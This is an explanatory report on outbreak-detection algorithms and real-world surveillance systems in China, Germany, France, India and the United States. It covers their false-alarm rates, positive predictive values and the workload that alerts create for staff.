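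An improved version uses the whole history, divided into seasonal periods, instead of a few weeks from each year. It also leaves out the most recent 26 weeks, because an outbreak that is already growing would otherwise raise the baseline it is compared against. When Salmon and colleagues ran both versions on German *Salmonella* Newport counts for 2011, the improved one produced fewer alerts and still detected that year's known outbreak.

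Both versions judge each week separately, so an outbreak that stays slightly above normal for a month may never cross the limit. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive weeks. Its running total is

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + (*x* − *μ*)/*σ* − *k*),

where *x* is the new count, *μ* the expected count and *σ* the standard deviation. The allowance *k* is the excess that the method ignores each week. The program raises an alert when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*.

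Suppose a clinic expects 10 cases a week with a standard deviation of 4, and sets *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 2. Fifteen cases are 1.25 standard deviations above normal, so a week with 15 cases adds 0.75 to the total. After three such weeks the total is 2.25 and the program raises an alert. A rule that applied a limit of 18 cases to each week separately would not have raised one. However, several slightly high weeks can also occur by chance, and the total then falls by only 0.5 a week when counts return to 10.

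### Comparing methods on the same data

In *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017) tested 21 methods on simulated weekly counts. They used 42 scenarios with different average counts, trends, seasonal patterns and amounts of random variation. For each scenario they made 100 baseline series of 12 years, then added outbreaks of different sizes to the earlier years and to the last 49 weeks, which gave 231,000 series. They ran every method on the last 49 weeks.

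The false-positive rate, the share of outbreak-free weeks with an alert, ranged from 0.7 to 59.9 percent. The probability of detecting an outbreak before it ended ranged from 43.3 to 84.4 percent in the results table, though the abstract gives the upper figure as 88.7 percent. The table below shows seven of the methods and also converts the false-positive rate into false alarms per year for one series.

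| Method | False-positive rate | False alarms per series per year | Outbreaks detected | Detected in first week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative binomial regression** | 0.7% | 0.4 | 44.8% | 36.3% |
| **Improved Farrington** | 1.0% | 0.5 | 43.3% | 34.0% |
| **Original Farrington** | 2.3% | 1.2 | 56.9% | 45.5% |
| **EARS C1 (the CDC's seven-point baseline)** | 6.9% | 3.6 | 66.3% | 57.4% |
| **Bayes 3** | 11.1% | 5.8 | 83.4% | 71.9% |
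| **CUSUM with a regression baseline** | 44.2% | 23 | 84.4% | 73.8% |
| **OutbreakP** | 59.9% | 31 | 70.4% | 67.9% |

Some of these trade-offs are much better than others. Suppose the hypothetical agency with 1,000 series and 20 outbreaks a year tested its data weekly. Using the original Farrington method instead of the improved one would produce about 680 more false alarms a year and detect 2.7 more outbreaks, or about 250 extra false alarms for each additional outbreak. Switching from Bayes 3, which sets its limit from comparable past weeks, to CUSUM with a regression baseline would produce about 17,000 more false alarms a year and detect one more outbreak every five years.

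Strict methods failed mostly by missing outbreaks rather than by detecting them late. The improved Farrington method took 1.23 weeks on average to detect an outbreak, compared with 1.16 weeks for one of the CUSUM variants. Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that none of the 21 methods was good enough for reliable monitoring in a large system.

Negative binomial regression had the highest positive predictive value, 68.4 percent, in a test where outbreaks took up 6.2 percent of the weeks. If outbreaks were ten times rarer, this value would be about 17 percent.

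The ranking also depends on settings. Bédubourg and Le Strat mostly used recommended or default values, which gave Bayes 3 a looser significance level than the Farrington methods. The CUSUM results in particular are weak evidence of how well the method can perform after tuning. Salmon and colleagues set up a related version for *Salmonella* Newport so that the chance of any false alarm in a year was below 10 percent.

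A fairer comparison sets the same false-alarm rate for each method. Kuang, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms*, used artificial data to tune three methods to give one false alarm every 20 days, or 5 percent of days. They then inserted 7,088 outbreaks into real daily counts of eight diseases in China. The moving percentile method detected 69.7 percent of the outbreaks, CUSUM 58.7 percent, and a method based on a weighted average of recent days 56.0 percent. The moving percentile method was also the fastest, with an average delay of 1.65 days compared with 2.52 for CUSUM. Actual false-alarm rates stayed close to the target, at 4.9 percent for moving percentiles and 5.9 percent for CUSUM.

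Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2009), in *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, found that the best method depended on how many false alarms they allowed. CUSUM methods did best overall at a false-alarm rate of around 5 percent, or about one every 20 days in each series. They may not be the best choice for an agency that can tolerate only one a year from each series.

### Does machine learning reduce false alarms?

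Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not clearly shown that machine learning reduces false alarms. To show this, researchers would need to set a new detector and an old one to catch the same share of outbreaks equally quickly, then count the false alarms from each.

The most direct recent comparison comes from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute. In *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems*, Hicketier, Bach and colleagues (2025) trained several models on German COVID-19 counts from 2020 to 2023. They compared the best model, a rotation forest (which combines many decision trees), with EARS C1.

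| | Rotation forest, national | EARS C1, national | Rotation forest, counties | EARS C1, counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outbreak periods detected** | 92% | 85% | 73% | 69% |
| **Detected within five days** | 89% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
| **Average days to detection** | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| **Outbreak-free days with an alert** | 20% | 1% | 20% | 2% |

Nationally, the forest detected outbreaks much faster than EARS but gave about 20 times as many false alarms. In the counties, the two detected similar shares of outbreaks, and the forest was about a day faster on average, but it raised false alarms on ten times as many days. On a day without an outbreak in any of Germany's 411 counties, the forest would produce about 82 false alarms and EARS about eight. Hicketier and colleagues reported EARS at only one setting, so their results don't show how well it would perform with as many false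 alarms as the forest.

The labels also favoured the forest. No list of true COVID-19 outbreaks existed, so three algorithms retrospectively marked periods of rising cases, and a day counted as part of an outbreak if at least two of them had marked it. The national labels broadly matched the waves that experts at the institute had identified. But the forest was trained on these labels and then tested on other data labelled in the same way, while EARS had no such training. EARS flagged only about 16 percent of outbreak days, largely because it detects sudden jumps and the labels often covered weeks of steady growth.

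An earlier German study has better labels and more encouraging results. In *Supervised learning using routine surveillance data improves outbreak detection*, Zacher and Czogiel (2022) used *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* outbreaks that health authorities had confirmed and reported to train a hidden Markov model, which treats each week as either normal or part of an outbreak. The model estimates from past outbreaks how much cases tend to rise and how likely an outbreak is to continue into the next week, then calculates the probability that one is under way.

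Zacher and Czogiel compared the model with the improved Farrington method across a range of thresholds, using data from more than 400 counties. On the real data, the model gave a better balance of detected outbreaks and false alarms. On simulated data, the two methods found similar shares of outbreaks. The comparison did not measure timeliness. When the two methods had the same sensitivity on real data, 17 percent of the detected *Salmonella* outbreaks and 32 percent of the detected *Campylobacter* outbreaks were found by only one method. An agency could find more outbreaks by running both, but it would also have to check the false alarms from both.

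Confirmed outbreaks are still imperfect labels because authorities do not report every rise in cases, so a correct alert can count as false. Most of the reported outbreaks also had only two or three cases, too few for either method to detect reliably.

Language models can look for illnesses that nobody has assigned to a category. In *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care*, Homburg, Danoe and colleagues (2025) built ERNIE, a system that searches family doctors' notes for unusual groups of patients. They inserted 30 invented consultations about West Nile virus, and ERNIE flagged 29, placing 27 of them in one cluster with six other patients. In notes from before the first confirmed Dutch case of COVID-19, it found a cluster of eight consultations that mentioned cough, headache and a metallic taste. But this was one of 32 clusters from January and February 2020, and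 staff at the time would not have known which one was important. ERNIE found no clusters in July 2022, a month without reported outbreaks, but one month is not enough to establish a false-alarm rate.

Results for other new systems are even harder to translate into false alarms. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform on which AI agents collect data, choose a forecasting model and write warnings. Its forecasts were 9.68 percent better than those of the next-best system on Chinese data and 14.04 percent better on American data, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate. Where there is enough past data, the warning level still depends partly on percentiles. A count at or above the historical median is enough for "watch", and one at or above the 90th percentile is "critical". If a disease stays as common as before, at least half of all weeks will be at "watch" or higher.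 The percentiles are also not adjusted for season, so an ordinary winter peak could be "critical".

*EpiGIS pro* tested its AI platform on known influenza peaks in Australia from 2022 to 2024. At its most sensitive setting, the platform raised only four alerts. Two were correct, and they covered 7.1 percent of the peak weeks. Influenza varies so much from year to year that many peak weeks were not unusual enough to stand out.

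A false-alarm rate can also depend on an arbitrary date. *DESA* (2025), which describes software for detecting epidemics from school absences, counts an alert as true only if it comes in the 14 days before a chosen reference date. An alert 15 days before would count as false, even if the same epidemic triggered it and the school gained an extra day to prepare.

### What simulations leave out

Researchers have to decide what an artificial outbreak looks like. Bédubourg and Le Strat used a formula to spread the cases over time, while Wang and colleagues enlarged or shrank one past outbreak for each disease. Kuang and colleagues took their patterns from published reports. Simulations based on past outbreaks are more realistic, but they can only use outbreaks that someone noticed. Slow outbreaks scattered over several regions are the least likely to be on record, yet Allévius and Höhle expect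 detectors to help most with these. A method can therefore score well in simulations and still be poor at finding the outbreaks that people miss.

Simulated baselines also tend to leave out sudden changes in testing and reporting. During a large *E. coli* outbreak in Germany in 2011, doctors tested more patients for other gut infections. Reported *Campylobacter* cases rose, which Salmon and colleagues say was probably due to more testing rather than more illness. The German system recorded only positive results, so a detector could not correct for the number of tests. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) describes a similar problem with internet searches, because people with flu may look up the same symptoms as people with the disease that an agency is tracking.

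COVID-19 changed testing and behaviour so quickly that the Farrington method was of limited use in England. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes how staff shortened the baseline to eight weeks and adjusted for the total number of tests. A short baseline adapts faster, but it has no data from the same season in earlier years. A simulation can include a sudden change in testing or behaviour if the researcher thinks of it beforehand, but it can't show how often such changes will happen.

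These simulations count an outbreak as detected as soon as the program raises an alert. In China's system, the alert is a text message to local staff, who must follow up by phone or in person and report back within 12 hours. In Songjiang, a lower threshold found small chickenpox outbreaks two days sooner, but the earlier alerts would help only if staff still checked each message promptly after months of false alarms. Researchers could add a response rate to a simulation, but they would have to measure it by observing staff at work.

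## What became of alerts in working systems

Agencies can learn whether an alert was worth raising only if someone checks it and records the result. China asks every county to do this, so its national system has by far the largest record of outcomes. Researchers in Germany, France and India have published smaller or less complete records. The share of alerts that matched something real ranges from well under 1 percent to about 75 percent, largely because the systems differ in what they count as an alert and as a success.

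### Single cases and unusual counts in China

The China Infectious Diseases Automated-alert and Response System (CIDARS) is the national system whose thresholds Wang and colleagues tested in Songjiang. It texts health staff immediately about a single case of a severe or rare disease, and at 8 a.m. the next day about an unusual count of a common disease. County staff check each alert and enter the result online.

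China's automated-alert system produced 386,578 alerts in 2014, according to Zhang, Lai and colleagues in *Performance of China infectious disease automated-alert and response system in 2014*. Yang, Li and colleagues (2017) give the figures for the previous three years in *China Infectious Diseases Automated-Alert and Response System (CIDARS)*.

| | 2011–2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-case alerts** | 242,355 | 163,649 |
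| **Confirmed as cases of the disease** | 100,232 (41.4%) | 80,923 (49.5%) |
| **Alerts from comparison with past counts** | 718,476 | 222,929 |
| **Judged to be suspected outbreaks** | 8,155 (1.14%) | 3,159 (1.42%) |

After a single-case alert, staff need to find out whether the patient has the disease. The chance is fairly high, because a doctor has already seen the patient and suspected measles, for example. After an alert based on a case count, most of the patients probably have the disease, and staff need to find out whether they form an outbreak. Ten children in a county may all have mumps without an outbreak at any one school. The 49.5 percent therefore reflects the accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses more than the quality of the software.

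The confirmation rate also depends on a few diseases. From 2011 to 2013, 95 percent of single-case alerts in China were for measles or severe hand, foot and mouth disease. Staff confirmed 25 percent of the measles alerts and 91 percent of those for severe hand, foot and mouth disease. They confirmed about half of the malaria alerts. The remaining 11 diseases, which include those that authorities fear most, produced 3,730 alerts, and staff confirmed only 9 percent of them. Two of 37 alerts for plague were real, as were one of 284 for pulmonary anthrax and none of 56 for SARS. These alerts are still easy to justify, because 3,730 in three years is a small number for a country of China's size and a missed case of SARS could be catastrophic.

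Single-case alerts more than doubled between 2012 and 2014. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Surveillance and Early Warning Systems of Infectious Disease in China*, attribute this to campaigns to eliminate measles and malaria, which led doctors to diagnose and report more cases. They also report that China's emergency reporting system, where staff must register confirmed outbreaks, received only 738 reports of infectious disease events in 2014. Most of the 3,159 suspected outbreaks that year therefore can't have been separate confirmed outbreaks.

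In CIDARS, a suspected outbreak is an alert that passed the first check and seemed to need a field investigation, perhaps because the patients lived close together. Yang and colleagues report that staff confirmed 2,490 of the 8,155 suspected outbreaks from 2011 to 2013, or one for every 289 alerts based on past counts. The proportion was a little lower in Zhejiang province in 2012, where 14,292 alerts of all kinds led to 123 suspected outbreaks and 33 confirmed ones, according to *The application of China Infectious Diseases Automated-alert and Response System in Zhejiang* (2013).

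An average county received about 80 count-based alerts a year and confirmed an outbreak from them once every three or four years. Staff responded to 99 percent of alerts. Half of the first results came back within about an hour of the text message, and 92 percent of alerts had a response within 24 hours. These times measure how long staff took to reply, not how long they spent working, but most checks seem to have been quick. For 64 percent of the count-based alerts, staff only looked at surveillance data. For the rest, they telephoned the hospital or the patients, either in addition to looking at the data or instead of it.

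After a quick check, staff could also dismiss the start of a real outbreak and record the alert as a false alarm. A response rate of 99 percent shows that staff filled in the form, but not how carefully they checked the data.

### Which diseases produce the false alarms

The average of one outbreak per 289 alerts hides enormous differences between diseases. The table uses Yang and colleagues' figures for 2011 to 2013.

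| Disease | Alerts from past counts | Confirmed outbreaks | Alerts per outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dengue** | 337 | 66 | 5 |
| **Rubella** | 15,044 | 209 | 72 |
| **Mumps** | 148,589 | 931 | 160 |
| **Hand, foot and mouth disease** | 171,693 | 807 | 213 |
| **Dysentery** | 73,133 | 35 | 2,090 |
| **Other infectious diarrhoea** | 198,679 | 74 | 2,685 |

Dengue had the best results even though its threshold was one of the loosest, the 50th percentile of past counts. Few people in China caught dengue at the time, so even a small rise was meaningful. *Evaluation of the Performance of a Dengue Outbreak Detection Tool for China* found that CIDARS detected every reported dengue outbreak with high specificity. By contrast, doctors reported 2.7 million patients with diarrhoea in three years, and almost none of the rises in their number turned out to be outbreaks.

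If CIDARS had stopped sending count-based alerts for dysentery and other diarrhoea, staff would have had 38 percent fewer count-based alerts to check. They would have lost the warning for at most 109 outbreaks, about 4 percent of the total. Whether the change would have been worthwhile depends on how serious those outbreaks were and how soon someone would have noticed them without the alerts.

CIDARS began in 2008 with its alert threshold at the 50th percentile for every disease that it compared with past years, in order to catch as many outbreaks as possible. A national review at the end of 2010 found many false alarms and, according to Kuang and colleagues, the poorest performance for diseases with many cases and few outbreaks. In December 2010 the developers raised the default to the 80th percentile for most diseases, and the figures in the table come from after that change.

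In a pilot in 208 counties, the program used the location of cases as well as a threshold. For common diseases, it raised an alert only if it also found a cluster in one township or a few neighbouring ones. Over the same three years, this version produced 24,007 alerts, compared with 57,662 from the standard version. It flagged 144 of the 159 outbreaks that staff reported, while the standard version flagged 153. The counties therefore avoided about 3,700 alerts for each additional outbreak missed. The typical delay before an alert also fell from three days to one, perhaps because the cluster test allowed the program to start checking at a lower case count.

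Five of the nine additional missed outbreaks were of influenza, which can rise across a whole county without forming a distinct cluster. An agency could therefore use the cluster test for mumps, where it more than halved the alerts and missed no additional outbreaks, and leave its influenza alerts unchanged.

### Did earlier alerts make outbreaks smaller?

False alarms may be acceptable if the true alerts help staff to stop outbreaks sooner. The best evidence on this from CIDARS is an evaluation in *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2014). The disease mostly affects children under five and is usually mild, though it kills hundreds of people a year in China.

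From May 2010 to April 2012, CIDARS raised 106,005 alerts for the disease. Staff investigated 2,361 of them in the field and confirmed 573 outbreaks, about one for every 185 alerts. The emergency reporting system recorded 618 outbreaks over the same period, so CIDARS had a sensitivity of 92.7 percent. Its specificity was 95.0 percent, but the counties had more than two million outbreak-free days in total, and about 104,000 of those days had an alert. Fewer than 0.4 percent of patients belonged to a recorded outbreak.

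Chance also accounts for some of the sensitivity. Outbreaks lasted 15 days on average, and a program that raised alerts at random on 5 percent of days would raise at least one in 54 percent of 15-day periods. If any alert in the county during an outbreak counts as detecting it, a random program would appear to detect about half of them. CIDARS did much better, but staff did not necessarily need its alerts to find the outbreaks. Under a separate rule, they had to investigate whenever a school or kindergarten had five cases in a week, or a village had three.

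Li and colleagues compared outbreaks from the two years before the disease joined CIDARS with those from the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Average cases per outbreak** | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| **Average days from first symptoms to official report** | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| **Average duration in days** | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| **Outbreaks with more than 20 cases** | 102 | 136 |
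| **Average cases in those outbreaks** | 55.0 | 29.2 |

The whole reduction in average size came from outbreaks with more than 20 cases, which became more common. The earlier average of 55 cases is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 34 to 76. A few very large outbreaks in the first two years could have produced much of the difference.

Li and colleagues had no control group because every county began receiving these alerts in the same month. Doctors had been required to report the disease only since May 2008, and staff may have become better at handling it. Kindergartens may have improved their hygiene, or a different strain may have become common. The comparison would have been much stronger if half the counties had started a year later.

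Even if CIDARS caused the entire reduction, 3.6 fewer cases in each of 618 outbreaks is about 2,200 fewer cases over two years, or one for every 48 alerts. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how long each check takes and how many of those cases would have been severe. Li and colleagues measured neither, but they called for simpler checks because so many false alarms affected staff workload and morale.

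### Automated alerts and local reports in Germany

In *Automatic Outbreak Detection Algorithm versus Electronic Reporting System* (2008), the German researchers Straetemans, Altmann and colleagues compared two years of automated alerts with the outbreaks that local health departments had reported, rather than asking staff to check each alert. They counted an alert as correct if it matched a reported outbreak by germ, local area and period. There were 3,582 alerts and 4,427 reported outbreaks with at least four cases.

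| | *Campylobacter* | Norovirus |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated alerts** | 781 | 2,801 |
| **Alerts that matched a reported outbreak** | 50 (6.4%) | 2,115 (75.5%) |
| **Reported outbreaks** | 118 | 4,309 |
| **Reported outbreaks that had an alert** | 52 (44.1%) | 2,538 (58.9%) |
| **Patients who belonged to a reported outbreak** | 3.3% | 71.4% |

The program's positive predictive value was 12 times as high for norovirus as for *Campylobacter* in the same country over the same two years. People usually catch *Campylobacter* separately, so an unusual number of cases in a week is mostly coincidence. Norovirus spreads easily through groups, so a rise in cases is likely to include an outbreak. Local departments may also be more eager to investigate and report norovirus.

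The 75.5 percent is probably too high. Norovirus outbreaks were so common that one alert could match as many as 26 of them, and an alert could easily coincide with an outbreak that had not caused it.

Straetemans and colleagues concluded that local departments detected local outbreaks better than the program did. But they used the departments' own reports as the list of true outbreaks, which made this result hard to avoid. If the program flagged an outbreak a department had overlooked, the alert would count as a false alarm, and some of the 731 unmatched *Campylobacter* alerts may have been correct detections of such outbreaks. The researchers also believed that departments detected outbreaks earlier, but they did not compare the dates.

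In the comparison, local departments knew about 1,837 outbreaks that the program had missed, 41 percent of the total. For a single town, the program was a poor substitute for local staff. Straetemans and colleagues recommended that national staff concentrate on alerts that might indicate an outbreak across several counties, which no single department can easily see. They also thought that improving local departments' reporting tools might be a better investment than extensive work on the algorithm.

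### Hospital laboratories in Marseille and Berlin

A hospital has some advantages over a national agency because its staff know where each patient has been and its laboratory can often test whether two patients have the same strain. *Real-Time Microbiology Laboratory Surveillance System to Detect Abnormal Events and Emerging Infections* (Abat, Chaudet and colleagues, 2015) lists the outcome of every alert that staff investigated at Marseille's four university hospitals over 55 weeks.

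The hospitals used two programs built in Excel. BALYSES counts how often the laboratory finds each species of bacteria and raises an alert if the weekly count is more than two standard deviations above its historical average. Staff confirmed 6 of its 21 alerts. One of the confirmed alerts involved a single patient who had caught *Aeromonas* from the leeches used in treatment. MARSS looks for unusual antibiotic resistance, and staff confirmed 16 of its 31 alerts.

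Seventeen of the MARSS alerts each concerned a single patient whose bacteria seemed to produce an enzyme that breaks down carbapenems, a class of powerful antibiotics. Further tests confirmed 15. The other 14 alerts concerned unusual numbers or groups of strains, and staff confirmed only one, a rise in resistant *E. coli* that they could not explain. As in China, an alert about a specific result in one patient was much more likely to be confirmed than an alert about a count.

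Both confirmation rates depend on judgement. Abat and colleagues counted six of the 21 BALYSES alerts as confirmed, or 29 percent. They called three other rises flagged by BALYSES true alarms but left them out of the six, apparently because nobody found a cause. Counting those three as confirmed, like the unexplained *E. coli* alert, would have raised the rate to nine out of 21, or 43 percent.

Staff had also removed some alerts before the count began. They discussed the programs' output at a weekly meeting and investigated only the alerts they considered valid. BALYSES tracked 611 species, of which 227 were not rare. If the counts for those 227 followed a normal distribution, chance alone would produce about five alerts a week, but the list contains only one every two or three weeks. Staff may therefore have dismissed most of the false alarms at the meeting. Abat and colleagues put the cost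 of setting up the programs at about €13,800, most of it for four months of a doctoral student's time, but this excludes the meetings and investigations.

In *Lean back and wait for the alarm?*, Schröder, Peña Diaz and colleagues (2020) started from known outbreaks instead of alerts. Infection control staff at the Charité hospital in Berlin had found 14 outbreaks in 2016 and 2017 by reviewing laboratory results and visiting wards. The researchers ran six algorithms on the old data to see which would have flagged these outbreaks in their first two weeks.

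Seven of the outbreaks involved bacteria that were rare on the ward. Five of the six algorithms flagged all seven, and the sixth, a version of CUSUM, flagged five. Schröder and colleagues point out that these outbreaks are easy to detect, because several patients with the same rare germ on one ward within a month are very likely to be connected. The software's main benefit is that it flags such clusters immediately.

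The other seven outbreaks involved common bacteria, and for these an algorithm also had to avoid raising too many alerts. The limit was lenient, allowing alerts in up to half of the two-week periods outside the outbreak. A simple method based on the normal distribution succeeded for all seven. The Farrington method succeeded for only one and raised too many alerts in the other six. Bédubourg and Le Strat had found the opposite problem in their simulations, with few false alarms but many missed outbreaks. The Farrington method's seasonal adjustment was no use on these wards, and a few patients more or less make a large difference to such small counts.

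This test can't show what share of alerts would have been real in daily use. Every data set contained a known outbreak, and nobody could tell whether an alert at another time was false or signaled an outbreak that staff had missed. Schröder and colleagues therefore did not calculate specificity.

### News reports in India

Health Sentinel, which India's National Centre for Disease Control has used since April 2022, searches online news in 13 languages (Pant, Grandhe and colleagues, 2025, *Health Sentinel*). The program discards foreign news sites, uses a classifier to remove articles that do not report a health event, and translates the rest into English. A language model then extracts the disease, the place and the number of cases or deaths. Finally, the program groups reports of the same event and passes them to public health experts.

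By 2025, Health Sentinel had extracted over 95,000 events from more than 300 million articles. Experts shortlisted over 3,500 of these events, or about 3.7 percent, as potential outbreaks. Pant and colleagues give three reasons why experts leave events off the list. Some are duplicates that the program failed to group, some are common outbreaks at the expected time of year, and some are diseases that are always present in the area. The other 96 percent therefore cannot all be counted as false alarms.

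An article about dengue during the monsoon may describe a real outbreak that officials are already fighting. The first article about it may have been useful, but a second adds nothing. Duplicates are likely because the program only groups articles from the same day, so an outbreak that stays in the news for a week could appear as seven events. Events that are not shortlisted still take up some of the experts' time, but many are repetitions or old news rather than mistakes about whether people are ill. Shortlisted events are only potential outbreaks, so the 3.7 percent could be higher or lower than the true positive predictive value.

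The number of alerts sent is also uncertain. *Measures taken by the government to use AI*, from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, put it at over 4,500 published alerts in March 2025. The developer, Wadhwani AI, put it at more than 5,000 by April 2025, according to Daily Excelsior's *AI tool in national disease surveillance helped issue over 5,000 alerts*. Shortlisting an event and sending an alert may be different steps, or one event may lead to alerts for several districts.

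Daily Excelsior also reports that the tool could have cut manual work by 98 percent. This figure comes from the developer and is plausible if it refers to reading the news, since nobody could read the 375,000 articles the program processes each day. It does not cover the work that follows. Experts still have to review about 150 events a day, and they publish 150 percent more events than in the years of manual scanning, which gives local officials more reports to deal with. The increase may include real outbreaks that used to go unnoticed, but Pant and colleagues do not say how many the districts confirmed.

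Health Sentinel reportedly extracted 96 percent of the events published in 2024, while people scanning the news found the other 4 percent. These figures leave out any outbreak that both missed, so the 96 percent is not the program's sensitivity. If staff scan less news by hand now that they have the program, they will also find fewer of the events that it misses.

In a small pilot in Kerala, India, in 2023, an algorithm searched the records of patients with fever at six private hospitals and found 88 clusters, according to Daily Excelsior. Staff verified ten as events and classified nine of those as outbreaks, including dengue and COVID-19.

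### No new disease in 1,700 alerts

Between October 2025 and September 2026, the Shanghai project that looks for unexplained pneumonia identified over 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia at more than 400 institutions and flagged over 1,700 as a possible public health risk, 刘 reports. Health staff investigated the flagged cases and ruled out unexplained pneumonia in all of them.

The patient records come from reporting software installed at over 50,000 Chinese medical institutions. When a patient may have a notifiable disease, the software prompts the doctor and fills in most of the report. The doctor confirms it, and the hospital's public health department then reviews it. At one hospital in Zhejiang, the reviewer rejected some syphilis reports because the patients had tested positive before surgery but lacked the two kinds of positive result required for a confirmed case. National officials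 credit the software with cutting the average time from diagnosis to report from 5.2 to 3.7 hours. That figure covers known diseases, so it doesn't show whether the software can find a new one.

The positive predictive value could be above zero even though none of the 1,700 alerts was real, but with 95 percent confidence it is below about one in 570. If each alert independently has a probability *p* of being real, the chance that all 1,700 are false is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,700</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.18 percent, or one in 570. Dividing three by the number of alerts gives nearly the same limit.

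The true positive predictive value is probably much lower, because new diseases are so rare. 刘 names three large outbreaks since 2000 that began with unexplained pneumonia: SARS, avian influenza in 2013 and COVID-19. If such a disease reached Shanghai once every ten years and the project always flagged it, the project would produce about 17,000 false alarms for each real alert. In nine years out of ten, its record would look exactly as it does now, and so would the record of a program that could never detect a new disease. The result therefore gives an upper limit for the positive predictive value but almost no information about sensitivity.

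The project could still be worth the money. If each check cost $500, as in the earlier example, 17,000 checks would cost $8.5 million, and detecting another COVID-19 even slightly sooner could save far more. The real cost may be higher, because staff get a first laboratory result within 24 hours but take three days on average to complete the initial investigation. Some alerts take less time, such as the three-patient cluster that Xinhua described, which investigators ruled out in less than a day because the patients had no close contact or common exposure.

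The project's value depends on whether it would flag a new disease before a doctor did. Researchers could test this by adding invented patients to the records, as Homburg and colleagues did in the Netherlands, or by running the program on records from early 2020. They could also check whether any of the 1,700 alerts led staff to an ordinary outbreak, such as influenza in a nursing home. Such an alert would count as a failure to find unexplained pneumonia but could still have helped the patients.

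From 2011 to 2013, CIDARS raised 760 single-case alerts for unexplained pneumonia across China, and staff confirmed two. Those alerts depended on a doctor deciding to report the patient. Shanghai alone now produces more than twice as many in under a year because software searches every record, although the two systems are only roughly comparable. The additional alerts may catch dangerous cases that doctors used to overlook or avoid reporting, but if doctors were already reporting the patients who mattered, most of the additional checks are unnecessary.

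### Why the results are hard to compare

A higher percentage in the table does not necessarily mean a better detector, because the systems differ in who selected the alerts, what counted as a success and how common the target disease was.

| System | Result | Why it is not directly comparable |
|---|---|---|
| **CIDARS, past counts, 2014** | 3,159 suspected outbreaks from 222,929 alerts (1.42%) | Many suspected outbreaks fail the field investigation |
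| **CIDARS, past counts, 2011–2013** | 2,490 confirmed outbreaks from 718,476 alerts (0.35%) | Staff may have dismissed some real outbreaks at the first check |
| **CIDARS, single cases, 2014** | 80,923 confirmed cases from 163,649 alerts (49.5%) | A confirmed case need not be part of an outbreak, and a doctor already suspected the disease |
| **Germany, *Campylobacter*** | 50 of 781 alerts matched a report (6.4%) | Departments may have missed or not reported some outbreaks |
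| **Germany, norovirus** | 2,115 of 2,801 alerts matched a report (75.5%) | With so many outbreaks, some matches were probably coincidence |
| **Marseille, BALYSES** | 6 of 21 alerts confirmed (29%) | Staff had already removed alerts that they considered invalid |
| **Marseille, MARSS** | 16 of 31 alerts confirmed (52%) | Most confirmed alerts were laboratory findings in one patient |
| **Berlin, six algorithms** | 5 to 7 of 7 outbreaks of rare bacteria and 1 to 7 of 7 of common bacteria | This measures the share of known outbreaks flagged, not the share of alerts that were real |
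| **Health Sentinel** | Over 3,500 of 95,000 events shortlisted (about 3.7%) | Unlisted events include real outbreaks, and shortlisted ones are unconfirmed |
| **Shanghai pneumonia project** | None of about 1,700 alerts confirmed | The target is so rare that even a perfect detector would usually find nothing in a year |

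## Staff time, ignored alerts and alert fatigue

County staff in China answered 99 percent of their alerts, but staff in the United States leave many unread. The CDC's national syndromic surveillance programme runs ESSENCE on data from across the country. Coletta and Zhou (2019), in *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?*, report that the programme produces about 35,000 alerts a week and a single local ESSENCE system can produce up to 5,000. They write that the people who should review these alerts frequently ignore them because there are so many.

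Assuming a first look at each alert takes five minutes, enough only to glance at a graph and a list of patients, 35,000 alerts a week nationally would take about 2,900 hours, or 73 full-time staff. A local system with 5,000 alerts a week would need ten. If one alert in 20 also needed two hours of phone calls, the national total would rise to about 160 staff.

If the same alerts were divided evenly among roughly 3,000 counties, each county would receive about 12 a week, or an hour's work. The difficulty is getting them to someone who has time to review them. Coletta and Zhou note that some states have a well-organised system for passing alerts to local departments, but many lack the resources.

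The figure of 35,000 may be out of date. By September 2023, the CDC's platform received data from about 6,500 health facilities and covered 78 percent of the country's emergency departments (Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, 2024). But adding hospitals does not necessarily produce more alerts, because the number of alerts depends largely on how many combinations of syndrome, county and age group the software tests.

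Some of the ignored alerts were worth reading. When Coletta and Zhou ranked the national list and investigated the top 20, they found a group of health workers exposed to the bacterium that causes meningococcal disease, and children who needed preventive treatment after contact with a bat at summer camp. Health departments already knew about some of the clusters found this way, but not all.

Agencies also can't know their false-alarm rate when alerts go unread. Burkom, Coberly and colleagues (2014), who develop alerting methods at Johns Hopkins, use the term "background alarm" instead of "false alarm" partly because health departments never investigate many of their alerts.

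### Which alerts staff read in North Carolina

North Carolina's system records whether staff have reviewed each alert. In *Integration of Syndromic Surveillance Data into Public Health Practice*, Samoff, Waller and colleagues (2012) analysed the alerts from 2009, which came from emergency department visits and calls to the state's poison centre. Two state epidemiologists and 11 hospital-based epidemiologists were responsible for the alerts.

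| | Emergency departments | Poison centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Alerts in 2009** | 14,858 | 961 |
| **Reviewed** | 3,715 (25%) | 788 (82%) |
| **Led to action** | 600 (4%) | 199 (21%) |
| **Share of reviewed alerts that led to action** | 16% | 25% |

"Action" included monitoring the situation or calling a hospital, so these percentages are not positive predictive values. The review rates are minimum estimates because a few people read alerts without recording that they had.

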